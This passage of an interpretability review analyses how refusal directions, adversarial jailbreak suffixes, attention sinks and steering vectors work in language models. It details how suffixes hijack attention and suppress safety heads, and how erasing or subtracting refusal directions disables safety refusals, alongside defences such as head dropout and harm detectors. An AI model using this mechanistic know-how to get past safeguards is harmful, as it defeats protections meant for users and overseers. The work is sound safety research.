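Son and colleagues propose that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it. In their tests, the component specific to knowledge refusals stayed small through most of the network, then sharply separated the two kinds of refusal in the last layers. They also examined which words the final-layer directions promote. The direction common to both kinds of refusal promoted "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two refusal directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy".

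This is good evidence that late layers help choose the wording, but the reason must affect the computation earlier too. A model has to detect an unfamiliar name or a sensitive request before it can commit to refusing, and the classifiers already transferred unevenly in early layers. Son and colleagues measured the specific component without adjusting for the length of the activation differences, so some of the late increase could come from longer vectors.

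They tested the directions by adding them to the activations for control prompts, which the models normally answered. In the fine-tuned Llama model, both directions greatly increased refusals on both kinds of control prompt. The effect was moderate in Qwen and weaker in Gemma. In an example from a matched pair, adding only the part specific to knowledge refusals produced a reply about missing information, while adding only the part specific to safety refusals produced one about safety.

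The Llama result shows that either direction can cause refusals outside its own category, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the cosine similarity between the two directions. However, Son and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can misclassify replies, and they didn't remove either direction to test whether ordinary refusals depend on it.

### Ambiguity, ignorance and harm

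Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions to the comparison. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B and repeated the steering experiments in Llama 3.2 3B. For each reason to abstain, they calculated a direction from 64 pairs of prompts that differed only in a phrase or two:

| Reason to abstain | Prompt that calls for abstention | Matched prompt |
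|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | The same question about the 2006 film |
| Ignorance | Who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harm | How to pick a front-door lock | How to draft a weekly meal plan |

At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine similarity was 0.163 between the ambiguity and ignorance directions, 0.190 between ignorance and harm, and 0.092 between ambiguity and harm. All three are low but larger than expected by chance. Two random directions in Qwen3-4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.02.

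Adding a direction in the middle layers generally made the model abstain more for the matching reason, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions had no clear effect. The ignorance and harm directions also affected abstention for the other two reasons. The ambiguity direction affected abstention on questions about unknown entities but not on harmful requests. In one case, subtracting the harm direction made the model name an actress for a film character who doesn't exist.

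Such effects are possible even with a low cosine. Subtracting a vector of length 16 along the harm direction also moves the activation by about $16 \times 0.19 \approx 3$ along the ignorance direction. Itai and colleagues report noticeable effects from vectors much smaller than 16, so this movement might be enough to change the reply. But it can't explain why harm affected ambiguity but not the reverse, because the cosine is the same both ways. Later layers must respond differently to the two directions, or refusals of harmful requests, which the unsteered model gave every time in the test, may be harder to weaken.

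Closely matched prompts produced more effective directions than prompts from unrelated datasets. This comparison somewhat favours the matched prompts, because Itai and colleagues built the test questions the same way. The judge also checked only whether the model abstained, not whether its answers were correct.

### Why the cosines differ

The three studies calculated their directions from different comparisons, so the cosines don't all measure the same thing. The table also includes a fourth study, Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?*, which used Llama 3.1 8B to compare refusing for safety with abstaining for lack of knowledge.

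| Study | What was compared with harmful versus harmless prompts | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Du and Hu | Impossible versus answerable questions | 0.087 |
| Du and Hu | Impossible questions: objected versus answered | 0.08 |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguous versus clear questions | 0.092 |
| Itai and colleagues | Invented versus real entities | 0.190 |
| Aaliyan | Questions beyond versus within the model's knowledge | 0.049 |
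| Son and colleagues | Unknown targets, refused, versus known targets, answered | 0.70 to 0.79 |

Du and Hu's result differs from the others partly because they measured the angle after removing the 100 directions along which answerable questions vary most. In the full residual stream, the mean cosine between impossibility and safety refusal is 0.240 rather than 0.087, and in one case it reaches 0.781.

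For example, the vectors (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87) have a cosine of about 0.25 because they share their first dimension. Without that dimension, they are perpendicular. Du and Hu attribute most of the shared part to topic, format and sentence structure, so they exclude it. Excluding it is reasonable for isolating impossibility, but later layers read the whole residual stream and could use the shared part too. The full-space direction detected impossible questions almost as well, with an AUC of 0.907.

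Du and Hu's average with the full residual stream is close to the 0.190 that Itai and colleagues found for ignorance and harm. Son and colleagues' result is still much higher. Differences between models are unlikely to be the main reason, since Son and colleagues measured 0.79 in Llama 3 8B, while Aaliyan found at most 0.18 at any layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

A more likely reason is that Son and colleagues chose prompts that the models refused and controls that they answered. Their directions therefore contain whatever a model represents when it is about to decline, as well as its reason for declining. Du and Hu's impossibility direction is based partly on many questions that the models answered, so it mostly reflects recognition of the problem. This largely resolves the apparent conflict between the two studies, because a model can recognise different problems separately and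 still use similar signals when it declines.

Son and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with those of Itai and colleagues, because both compared invented entities with real ones. But Itai and colleagues didn't require the model to abstain on every prompt about an invented entity. They also used Qwen3-4B mainly in its thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it replies, so its activations at the end of the prompt may not yet reflect a decision to decline. Their questions about invented entities and their harmful requests came from different datasets, whereas Son and colleagues matched topic and wording across both kinds of refusal.

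That matching could also have inflated the overlap. Son and colleagues used a language model to write their controls and told it to prefer public institutions for both kinds of prompt. In the phone-number example, both controls replace a person with an institution, so the two directions may share a difference between people and institutions that is unrelated to refusal. Son and colleagues found that the refused prompts were less similar to each other than the controls were, which is evidence against shared wording as the explanation. But the difference between people and institutions could still have inflated the overlap, because two controls about institutions would also be especially similar.

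Using the same controls to calculate two refusal directions can make the directions overlap. Joad and colleagues found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between directions for different kinds of refusal, but they calculated most of these directions using the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the average activations for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Both refusal directions start from the harmless corner, so the angle between them is 60° and their cosine is 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing special in common. Son and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own controls.

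### Removing safety refusal and testing other abstention

Interventions can test for a shared mechanism without relying on cosines. If abstention for lack of knowledge depends on the safety-refusal direction, erasing that direction should make this abstention less frequent. Aaliyan erased the direction in Llama 3.1 8B. In the most effective setting, safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, but abstention for lack of knowledge went from 82% to 88%, a difference that could be due to chance.

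This is the clearest evidence here that one kind of abstention can persist after the main direction for another is removed. It doesn't show that the reverse is true, because erasing the knowledge direction had only a weak effect, even though a classifier could extract the information perfectly from the activations. Aaliyan found similarly low cosines in Qwen3-8B (−0.04) and Gemma 2 9B (0.12), but the main removal result comes from Llama.

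Joad and colleagues found a less complete separation. After they erased the safety direction, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, had no determinable answer, exceeded the model's abilities, or treated the model as human. Models seem to have other ways of refusing these requests, besides the component that all the categories share.

The steering results from Itai and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite, since subtracting the harm direction made Qwen3-4B abstain less on questions about invented entities. But subtracting a direction is different from erasing it. Suppose the activation for such a question extends 2 units along the harm direction. Erasing the direction changes this to 0, whereas subtracting 16 units changes it to −14, which may be far outside the normal range and could push the model towards answering. Subtraction could therefore reduce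 abstention even if the model doesn't normally use the harm direction to detect questions it can't answer.

Son and colleagues only added directions, so their results don't show whether either kind of refusal needs the shared direction. A more direct test would be to erase the safety direction in their models and then run the matched knowledge prompts. If knowledge refusals also collapsed, the high cosine would reflect a mechanism that both kinds of refusal depend on. If they survived, as in Aaliyan's experiment, the shared direction would be only one of the ways the models produce knowledge refusals.

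## How adversarial suffixes draw attention and weaken refusal

Erasing a refusal direction requires access to a model's activations, but a jailbreak can weaken refusal through the prompt alone. One common jailbreak adds an adversarial suffix after the harmful request. The suffix is a string of tokens, often meaningless to a reader, that a search program selected because it makes the model more likely to comply.

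*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. The results held across several models and methods of producing suffixes.

These are relative changes, and each is the largest the study observed. An increase of 276% multiplies the success rate by 3.76, which is possible only if the rate starts below 27%. An attack that worked on 20% of requests would work on 75%. An 84% cut would lower a 50% rate to 8%. The success rate rose and fell with the sinks, so they appear to help cause it. Some attacks succeeded even after the largest cut, either because the sinks kept some influence or because suffixes also work in other ways.

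### How a sink can push against refusal

The study attributes the effect to changes that sink tokens add along the refusal direction. These changes accumulate over the layers and leave the residual stream less aligned with refusal. The study describes them as "aligned with the refusal direction", but their net effect must be in the opposite direction, because adding the refusal direction makes refusal more likely.

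A sink that does this is not performing a no-op. It is closer to the broadcasting sinks in image models. But a suffix could also weaken refusal without writing anything, because a head's attention weights must sum to one. The amount that a head writes along the refusal direction $\hat r$ at position $i$ is

$$\hat r^\top \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, \hat r^\top W_O v_j$$

Suppose an attention head gives 80% of its weight to a harmful request and 20% to the first token. At full weight, the request would contribute 1 along the refusal direction and the first token 0, so the head writes 0.8. A suffix then takes 60% of the weight. The other tokens keep their proportions, which leaves 32% for the request and 8% for the first token. If the suffix has a value of zero, the head now writes 0.32. If it would instead contribute −0.5 at full weight, the head writes 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.02.

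A no-op sink can produce the first of these effects, dilution. The second requires a value vector that opposes refusal, and the reported changes along the refusal direction suggest that the suffix has one. An experiment could separate the two effects, because increasing attention to the suffix strengthens both, while scaling up its value vector strengthens only the second.

### Whether suffix sinks have larger values

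First-token sinks in language models usually have small values. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found, in several model families, that sinks later in a text can have small values too. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, some tokens more than a thousand positions into a text behaved normally until layer 22, where the feed-forward part of the layer turned their vectors towards the first token's direction. These tokens began to attract attention, and their values became smaller than those of ordinary tokens. These late sinks look like more places for a head to do nothing.

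Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, describe late sinks that do write to the residual stream. In one head of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, some tokens attended to one sink and some to another. Each group received a shared change, or "tag", and the grouping was still visible in the residual stream 14 layers later. They suggest that first-token sinks switch heads off, while sinks at later tokens mark the text that follows them. Their evidence for the tags comes mainly from plots of how token vectors cluster.

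Neither study tested adversarial suffixes, and it is still unknown whether suffix sinks have larger values than first-token sinks. A late sink can apparently be of either kind, so its position doesn't show which kind it is. Besides the size of the value, Fesser and colleagues found another possible sign in their toy models, where the updates that a broadcasting sink caused at different positions were nearly all multiples of one vector.

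The direction of the value may matter more than its size, however. Suppose the suffix causes 1,000 heads to each write an update of size 0.01 along the refusal direction. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.3 in size. If all the updates are negative, the total is −10. A suffix sink could therefore be close to a no-op in every head and still weaken refusal, as long as the small updates are consistently negative. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports an accumulation over layers that is compatible with this, but also with a few large updates.

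### Suffixes that dominate attention

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined why some suffixes work on many harmful requests they weren't designed for, while others work on few. It studied suffixes generated by GCG, an influential 2023 method. The attack depended on information flowing from the suffix to the last tokens of the chat format, just before the reply. Suffixes that worked on more requests dominated this flow more strongly. Suppressing this dominance at least halved attack success, with little loss of performance on other tasks.

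This agrees with the sink study on the main point, that reducing a suffix's influence through attention makes it less effective. The refusal direction also appears to matter in both accounts. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among suffix properties, whether a suffix transferred was most strongly related to how far it pushes activations away from the refusal direction.

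Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the harmful request loses in a jailbreak prompt. For each attention head, they divided the request's share of attention in the jailbreak prompt by its share when it stood alone. They tested 100 harmful requests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search for a suffix to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so this further drop did not come from adding text.

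The ratio also fell with AutoDAN, which surrounds the request with readable text, and with many-shot jailbreaks, which precede it with a long series of examples. When Hu and colleagues replaced part of the surrounding text with a placeholder, attention to the request recovered and fewer attacks worked. This is weaker evidence than editing attention directly, because the replacement also removes the information in that text.

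Their proposed defence does edit attention, by dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ below 1 before applying softmax. This makes large weights larger and small ones smaller. With $T = 0.5$, a 2:1 ratio between two tokens' weights becomes 4:1. They report that the defence resists several kinds of jailbreak while preserving performance on ordinary requests.

Sharpening doesn't necessarily restore attention to the request, though. If the suffix already has more weight than the request, sharpening widens the gap. Hu and colleagues accept this possibility and argue that the model may then lose track of the harmful request and fail to answer it. Attack success would then fall without the model refusing, because it would have misunderstood the request. The sink study's results suggest that attack success would rise instead, since strengthening suffix sinks made attacks more successful. Measuring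 how many failed attacks end in refusal would help decide between these two predictions.

Attention to the adversarial tokens also doesn't always show whether they work. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports successful attacks in which the tokens came before the request. Attention stayed mainly on the request at most layers, although the added tokens received more attention at earlier layers. Researchers who examine only suffixes and later layers could miss this pattern.

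### The heads that jailbreaks suppress

The studies of attention dominance measure where heads look. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, instead measured what heads write along the refusal direction. They scored head $h$ by

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h^\top r|}{\|r\|}$$

where $O_h$ is its output at the last token and $r$ is the refusal direction. On 50 harmful requests, much the same heads received the highest scores each time, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Ablating a moderate number of the top heads made four Llama and Qwen models produce far more harmful replies. In jailbreak prompts, the combined score of the top eight heads was consistently lower than for the plain request.

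The score doesn't include the sign of what a head writes along the refusal direction, so a head that writes strongly against refusal can score as high as one that writes for it. A lower score shows that these heads write less along that direction, but it can't reveal whether a jailbreak has reversed a head.

Ablating heads also produced replies that looked cautious. When Huang and colleagues ablated 100 heads in Qwen 7B, 4% of the model's replies to harmful requests began with an apology and a statement that it was not sure what the user meant. With 200 heads ablated, 46% did. The researchers attribute this to growing incoherence, but a keyword search for refusals could have counted these replies as a recovery of safety.

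Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, separated attention heads that jailbreaks suppress from those that stay active. From about 10,000 attack attempts, they kept only those in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the attacked version, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B. In each model, about 20 heads responded to plain harmful requests but responded much less under attack, and more than 60% of these were in the first four layers. A similar number, mostly in layers 5 to 12, responded even more strongly under attack.

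To test the suppressed heads, Yin and colleagues pushed their outputs away from refusal on harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Changing eight heads raised attack success from about zero to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2, while changing about 20 random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing a few heads is enough to prevent refusal, although Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may also use other pathways. Many of the random heads presumably had little to do with harm, so a stricter control would have changed heads that respond to harm but stay stable under attack.

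The two studies place the vulnerable heads in different layers, partly because they used different methods. Huang and colleagues counted only what a head writes directly along the refusal direction. Yin and colleagues traced the direction backwards through the attention heads, so an early head could score highly by influencing later ones. Yin and colleagues also went no higher than layer 12 in Llama 3 and layer 14 in Llama 2, which excluded the upper layers where Huang and colleagues found some of their most important heads.

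Yin and colleagues also calculated how much each token contributed to a head's activity. In the suppressed heads, the words of the original request contributed about as much as they did in the heads that stayed active. The text added by the attack made the difference, with a median contribution of about −1.5 standard deviations in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the others. This seems to favour a push against refusal over simple dilution. But the contribution of token $k$ is

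$$z_k = a_k\,\frac{p_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $a_k$ is its attention weight, $p_k$ is the projection of its value onto the head's version of the refusal direction, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that projection on harmless prompts. If $\mu$ is 3 and $\sigma$ is 1, added text with a value of zero and half of the attention also scores −1.5. A negative contribution could therefore come from a no-op.

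### Training that spreads safety across heads

Huang and colleagues reasoned that if a few heads carry most of the refusal signal, spreading it across more heads should make a model safer. Their method, attention head dropout, sets each head's output to zero with 50% probability during safety training and doubles the outputs of the rest. Each dropped head performs an exact no-op for that training step, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on any particular head. They fine-tuned with dropout on 256 harmful instructions, and added ordinary instructions without dropout to preserve the model's other abilities.

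After this training, harmful replies increased much more slowly as Huang and colleagues ablated the top heads. The table shows the share of harmful replies under three kinds of attack, before and after training.

| Model | Readable templates (AutoDAN-HGA) | Suffixes (SI-GCG) | Adaptive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
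| Qwen 7B | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose from 79.1% to 81.1% in Llama 2 and fell slightly in the other three models, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. MMLU scores changed by about one percentage point or less. But the original models used for comparison had not received the additional safety training. Comparing the new models with versions trained on the same examples without dropout would show how much of the improvement comes from spreading safety across heads.

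### What the model still detects, and other jailbreaks

Some heads stay active under attack, so a program can check the activations for harmful requests even when the model complies. Yin and colleagues built such a detector without training a new model. On a benchmark that includes jailbreaks, it identified harmful requests with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.27 for Gemma 2B's own refusals. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

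In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of harm. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the two are compatible if the harm signal weakens but remains readable. Yin and colleagues measured average activity in the middle layers under attack at 56% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama 2, and 72% in Llama 3. These averages ignore sign, so they don't show how much of the remaining activity favours refusal.

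The evidence about sinks covers only suffixes. Persuasion and role play are usually spread across the whole request, so there may be no separate string whose attention researchers could amplify or block. The studies of attention slipping and suppressed heads include some readable and many-shot jailbreaks, but Yin and colleagues pooled the attacks, so their results don't show whether each kind suppresses the same heads. The earlier persona experiments suggest that role play could also act later, by stopping a model from using a refusal signal it has already computed.

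Some evidence suggests that several kinds of jailbreak share a mechanism. Ball and colleagues found that a vector calculated from one class of jailbreak could make other, dissimilar classes less effective. Cipher jailbreaks may be an exception. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell et al. (2026) found that they transfer between models far less often than persona-style jailbreaks do. A disguised request may not need to suppress refusal if the model doesn't recognise it at first. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, initially failed to recognise the hidden word "bomb".

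## How steering vectors pass through attention heads

A steering vector changes the activations at existing tokens, whereas an adversarial suffix adds new tokens for attention heads to read. The vector can change where a head attends, through its queries and keys, or what it copies, through its values. When most of a head's attention goes to an attention sink, changing its queries or keys could move that attention to other tokens, but changing those tokens' values has little effect while they receive almost no attention.

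### Refusal steering in three models

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced refusal steering through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They calculated a refusal direction as a difference in means and applied it at one layer to every token of the prompt and reply. The models answered at least 99% of harmless requests before the direction was added and at most 3% after. Subtracting the direction on harmful requests raised the attack success rate from at most 4% to between 80% and 85%.

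They then ran each model on the same text with and without the vector, and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. They measured the effect by how much higher the model scored the next token it would output with steering than the one it would output without steering. About 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen recovered 85% of the effect when all other connections kept their unsteered activations. The other connections recovered almost nothing on their own.

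In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two refusal vectors with gradient descent. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits shared about 90% or more of their connections, and each vector kept most of its effect when it could act only through another vector's circuit. Vectors that point in fairly different directions can therefore steer through the same components. The circuits may overlap partly because of the training data, since Cheng and colleagues used the difference-in-means vector to produce the compliant replies used to train the other two.

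Almost none of the most important connections led to queries or keys. Cheng and colleagues tested whether steering depends on these connections. At every step of the reply, they ran the model without steering, saved its attention weights, and used those weights in the steered run. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution to the values or to the input of the feed-forward layers. The table gives rates for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, in that order.

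| Part frozen or removed | Harmless requests answered (lower is better) | Attack success rate (higher is better) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 3%, 2% | 80%, 85%, 83% | |
| Attention weights | 3%, 14%, 7% | 74%, 70%, 70% | 8.83 points |
| Values | 57%, 99%, 49% | 6%, 25%, 33% | 64.00 points |
| Direct contribution to values | 35%, 89%, 19% | 20%, 47%, 37% | 47.00 points |
| Direct contribution to feed-forward layers | 29%, 53%, 62% | 57%, 9%, 50% | 45.17 points |

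The losses are in percentage points. Steering normally changed these rates by about 89 points on average. Freezing the attention weights therefore removed about a tenth of the effect, and freezing the values removed about 72%. The losses overlap because a feed-forward layer can process what an earlier head has copied.

The saved attention weights came from an unsteered model processing a reply that had been generated with steering. If the reply began with "I cannot", those words could influence attention in both runs. The test therefore shows that the vector's effect depends little on changing attention directly, but the steered text may still change it.

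### The steering value vector

Cheng and colleagues derived a formula for what a head copies from a steering vector. Suppose that the vector is $r$ and its strength is $\alpha$, so the residual stream at position $j$ becomes $h_j + \alpha r$. Before attention, RMSNorm divides this by its root mean square, $n_j$, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight from $\gamma$:

$$\gamma \odot \frac{h_j + \alpha r}{n_j} = \frac{\gamma \odot h_j}{n_j} + \frac{\alpha\,(\gamma \odot r)}{n_j}$$

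The head multiplies both parts by its value matrix $W_V$, averages them over positions with its attention weights $a_{ij}$, and multiplies the result by $W_O$. Its output is then

$$\mathrm{output}_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\frac{\gamma \odot h_j}{n_j} \;+\; \alpha \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \frac{a_{ij}}{n_j}\Big)\, u, \qquad u = W_O W_V (\gamma \odot r)$$

The vector $u$ is the head's steering value vector. It depends on the steering vector and the head's weights, and the text affects only the number that multiplies $u$. The steering vector stays in the residual stream, so every head in later layers adds its own version of $u$.

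If $n_j$ is the same number $n$ at every position, the multiplier is $\alpha/n$, because the attention weights sum to one. The head then adds the same steering signal wherever it attends. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) had derived this simpler result by leaving out normalisation. The result helps explain why freezing attention had so little effect on refusal steering. Moving attention between two tokens with similar $n_j$ changes the ordinary content that a head copies but hardly changes the steering signal.

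To interpret these vectors, Cheng and colleagues calculated which words each one would promote if it went straight to the model's output. For head 1 in layer 16 of Gemma, the top words included "prohibition" and "forbidding". When they applied the same method directly to one of the trained steering vectors, they found only unrelated strings, such as "httphttps", but that vector's steering value vectors promoted words such as "never" and "wouldn". Head 6 in layer 17 worked against the steering, and its vector became interpretable only after they reversed its sign.

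Setting 85% to 96% of the steering vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, also preserved most of its effect. In Llama, a version of the vector with nine nonzero entries out of 3,072 lowered the attack success rate on another set of harmful requests by only about 5%.

### Why a resting head should pass on little of the signal

The assumption that all tokens have similar sizes fails at a sink with a massive activation. What follows is an inference from the formula that Cheng and colleagues derived, since they did not measure sinks separately. Suppose that every ordinary token has size $n$, that the sink is $K$ times as large, and that a head gives the sink a share $p$ of its attention. Compared with a head that attends only to ordinary tokens, it passes on a fraction

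$$(1-p) + \frac{p}{K}$$

of the steering signal. If the sink receives 95% of the attention and is 100 times as large, this is $0.05 + 0.0095$, or about 6%. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% of attention on ordinary tokens, because normalisation reduces the vector at the sink to a hundredth of its usual strength. If the sink received 60% of the attention, the head would pass on about 41%.

If the sink had an ordinary size, $K$ would be 1 and the fraction would be 100%. The sink's value is normally close to zero, but steering would then add the same component to it as to every other token's value, so a head performing a no-op would write its steering value vector at full strength. A massive activation may therefore protect dormant heads from steering, in addition to giving the first token a constant key.

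The 6% applies to the head's output before further normalisation. Gemma 2 also normalises the combined output of each attention layer, which could enlarge a weak signal again if most heads in that layer were dormant. The estimate assumes the sink is already large when the vector is added. Steering in an earlier layer could interfere with the process that creates the massive activation.

One could test this directly by adding the vector at every token except the first and comparing the result with adding it at every token. If the inference is right, the difference should be small in models with massive activations and larger in models that have sinks but much smaller activations, such as some of those that Sun and colleagues trained with extra normalisation.

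In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) successfully steered the model by adding vectors only at positions after the user's prompt. This shows that steering at the first token is unnecessary for the behaviours they studied, though it could still have an effect.

*Deep Noir* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. In a spam-detection task with Llama 3.2 1B, it replaced one token at a time with a padding token, and replacing the start token was among the changes that weakened steering most. But replacing the start token may also damage the sink, so the result could mean that steering works better when the sink is intact, even if the vector does nothing at the sink.

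Some methods scale the vector to the size of each token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

$$h_j \rightarrow h_j + \alpha\,\|h_j\|\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 1. The steering signal would not vanish at a massive activation with this rule. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a perpendicular vector, it would turn the first token's vector by about 27°, compared with 0.6° if an ordinary-sized vector were added to one 100 times as long. Such a large turn could change the sink's key and value. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations instead of adding to them, so its effect wouldn't shrink with a token's size either. If these methods are applied to every token, they may disturb sinks more than ordinary steering does.

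### Steering a single token

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested how long steering has to last. They steered only the last token of the prompt and, in some versions, the first few tokens of the reply. Across four models and five tasks, steering a single token often kept much of the control of continuous steering and did less damage to the models' general abilities. It also affected the format of final answers after long reasoning. Later tokens can attend to the edited position, and the first words of the reply also influence the rest.

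Editing one token can provably have the same effect on a head as adding a token to the prompt. Suppose the last prompt token has an unnormalised attention weight of 2 and a value of $v_t$, and an extra token would have a weight of 3 and a value of $v_p$. Together they would contribute $2v_t + 3v_p$ to the weighted sum and 5 to the softmax denominator. A single token with a weight of 5 and a value of $0.4v_t + 0.6v_p$ makes the same contributions.

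Such an edit exists if some change to the token's vector alters its attention score but not its value. The proof covers one head and one query, with the rest of the context fixed. For other queries, the error is at most proportional to their distance from a set of queries where the match is exact.

This edit has to change both the key and the value, whereas the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues studied worked mostly through values. A vector that changes only the last prompt token's value will mainly affect heads that already attend to that token, and a dormant head would still not attend to it.

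### Steering queries redirects attention

A vector added only to a head's queries cannot change the values in that layer, so it has to act through the attention weights. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this kind of steering. Adding $\lambda r_q$ to the query at position $i$ changes the score of token $j$ to

$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} + \frac{\lambda\, r_q^\top k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

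Only differences between scores affect softmax. Compared with token $m$, token $j$ gains

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt d}\; r_q^\top (k_j - k_m)$$

A moderate change in attention scores can activate a dormant head. In the earlier example, a sink with a score of 4 received 86% of the attention, and nine tokens with scores of 0 shared the rest. If steering lowers the sink's score by 2 relative to the others, its share falls to 45%, and the weight on ordinary tokens rises from 14% to 55%. The head would then write about four times as much of those tokens' content into the residual stream.

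Luo and colleagues call this kind of change attention rerouting, and attribute much of the damage from query steering to it. They define a head's focus tokens as the smallest set of tokens that together receive 80% of its attention. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens. Counting each head at each step of the reply as one case, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases at a steering strength of 4.

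This can affect reasoning. In one GSM8K question, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip of one fifth. When Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking, its response was that the cost of the pizza was not provided. At a steering strength of 5, 11 of its 100 answers to GSM8K questions included a false claim that information was missing, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 53%.

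### Removing the harmful part of the vector

One remedy would be to remove every part of the query vector that changes attention, which would in principle eliminate query steering completely. In practice, Luo and colleagues could remove only the main directions along which keys vary, but even removing those that accounted for 20% of the variance largely eliminated the steering effect.

Their method, SKOP, protects only the balance between focus tokens and tail tokens. It uses 4,000 examples of ordinary tasks to calculate

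$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(k_a - k_b)(k_a - k_b)^\top\big]$$

where $a$ is a focus token and $b$ is a tail token. The main eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the directions in which the two kinds of key differ most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, SKOP replaces the query vector with

$$\tilde r_q = (I - UU^\top)\, r_q$$

For example, if focus and tail keys differed only along $(1, 0)$, a query vector of $(3, 4)$ would become $(0, 4)$. It would no longer move attention between the two groups but could still change how attention is divided within each group. SKOP removes enough directions to cover 90% of the total in $\Sigma$, but only in the 20% of heads where the original vector would disturb the balance most. The other heads receive the original vector.

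The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. A language model scored power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. Rimsky and colleagues introduced the residual-stream method. ARC is a benchmark of science questions.

| Steering method | Power-seeking | TruthfulQA | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Residual stream | 2.49 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Queries | 2.55 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
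| Queries with SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

SKOP preserved nearly all of the effect of query steering and most of the model's reasoning ability. Some other methods steered more strongly, as residual-stream steering did on TruthfulQA, but they did much more damage. Luo and colleagues chose the strength that maximised each method's steering effect, so the other methods would probably do less damage at lower strengths. SKOP also preserved more ability than unmodified query steering in a comparison across a range of strengths.

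Shorter vectors do not explain the improvement. Luo and colleagues shortened the vectors in the high-risk heads to the length they have after SKOP, without changing their direction. The TruthfulQA score was almost the same as with SKOP (64.5 compared with 64.1), but average accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was only 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP.

They also split each vector in the high-risk heads into the part that SKOP keeps and the part that it removes, and steered with each part alone. The kept part produced 88% of the full vector's gain on TruthfulQA but only 21% of its loss in accuracy. The removed part produced little gain and 63% of the loss.

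SKOP kept its advantage on long texts. When the model had to find a fact in a text of 16,000 tokens, its retrieval accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. The steering vector was meant to make the model put its reply in quotation marks, and the model did so 36.4% of the time with query steering and 71.6% with SKOP. At 1,000 tokens, SKOP was slightly less effective than query steering at producing the quotation marks.

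### Whether SKOP protects the sink

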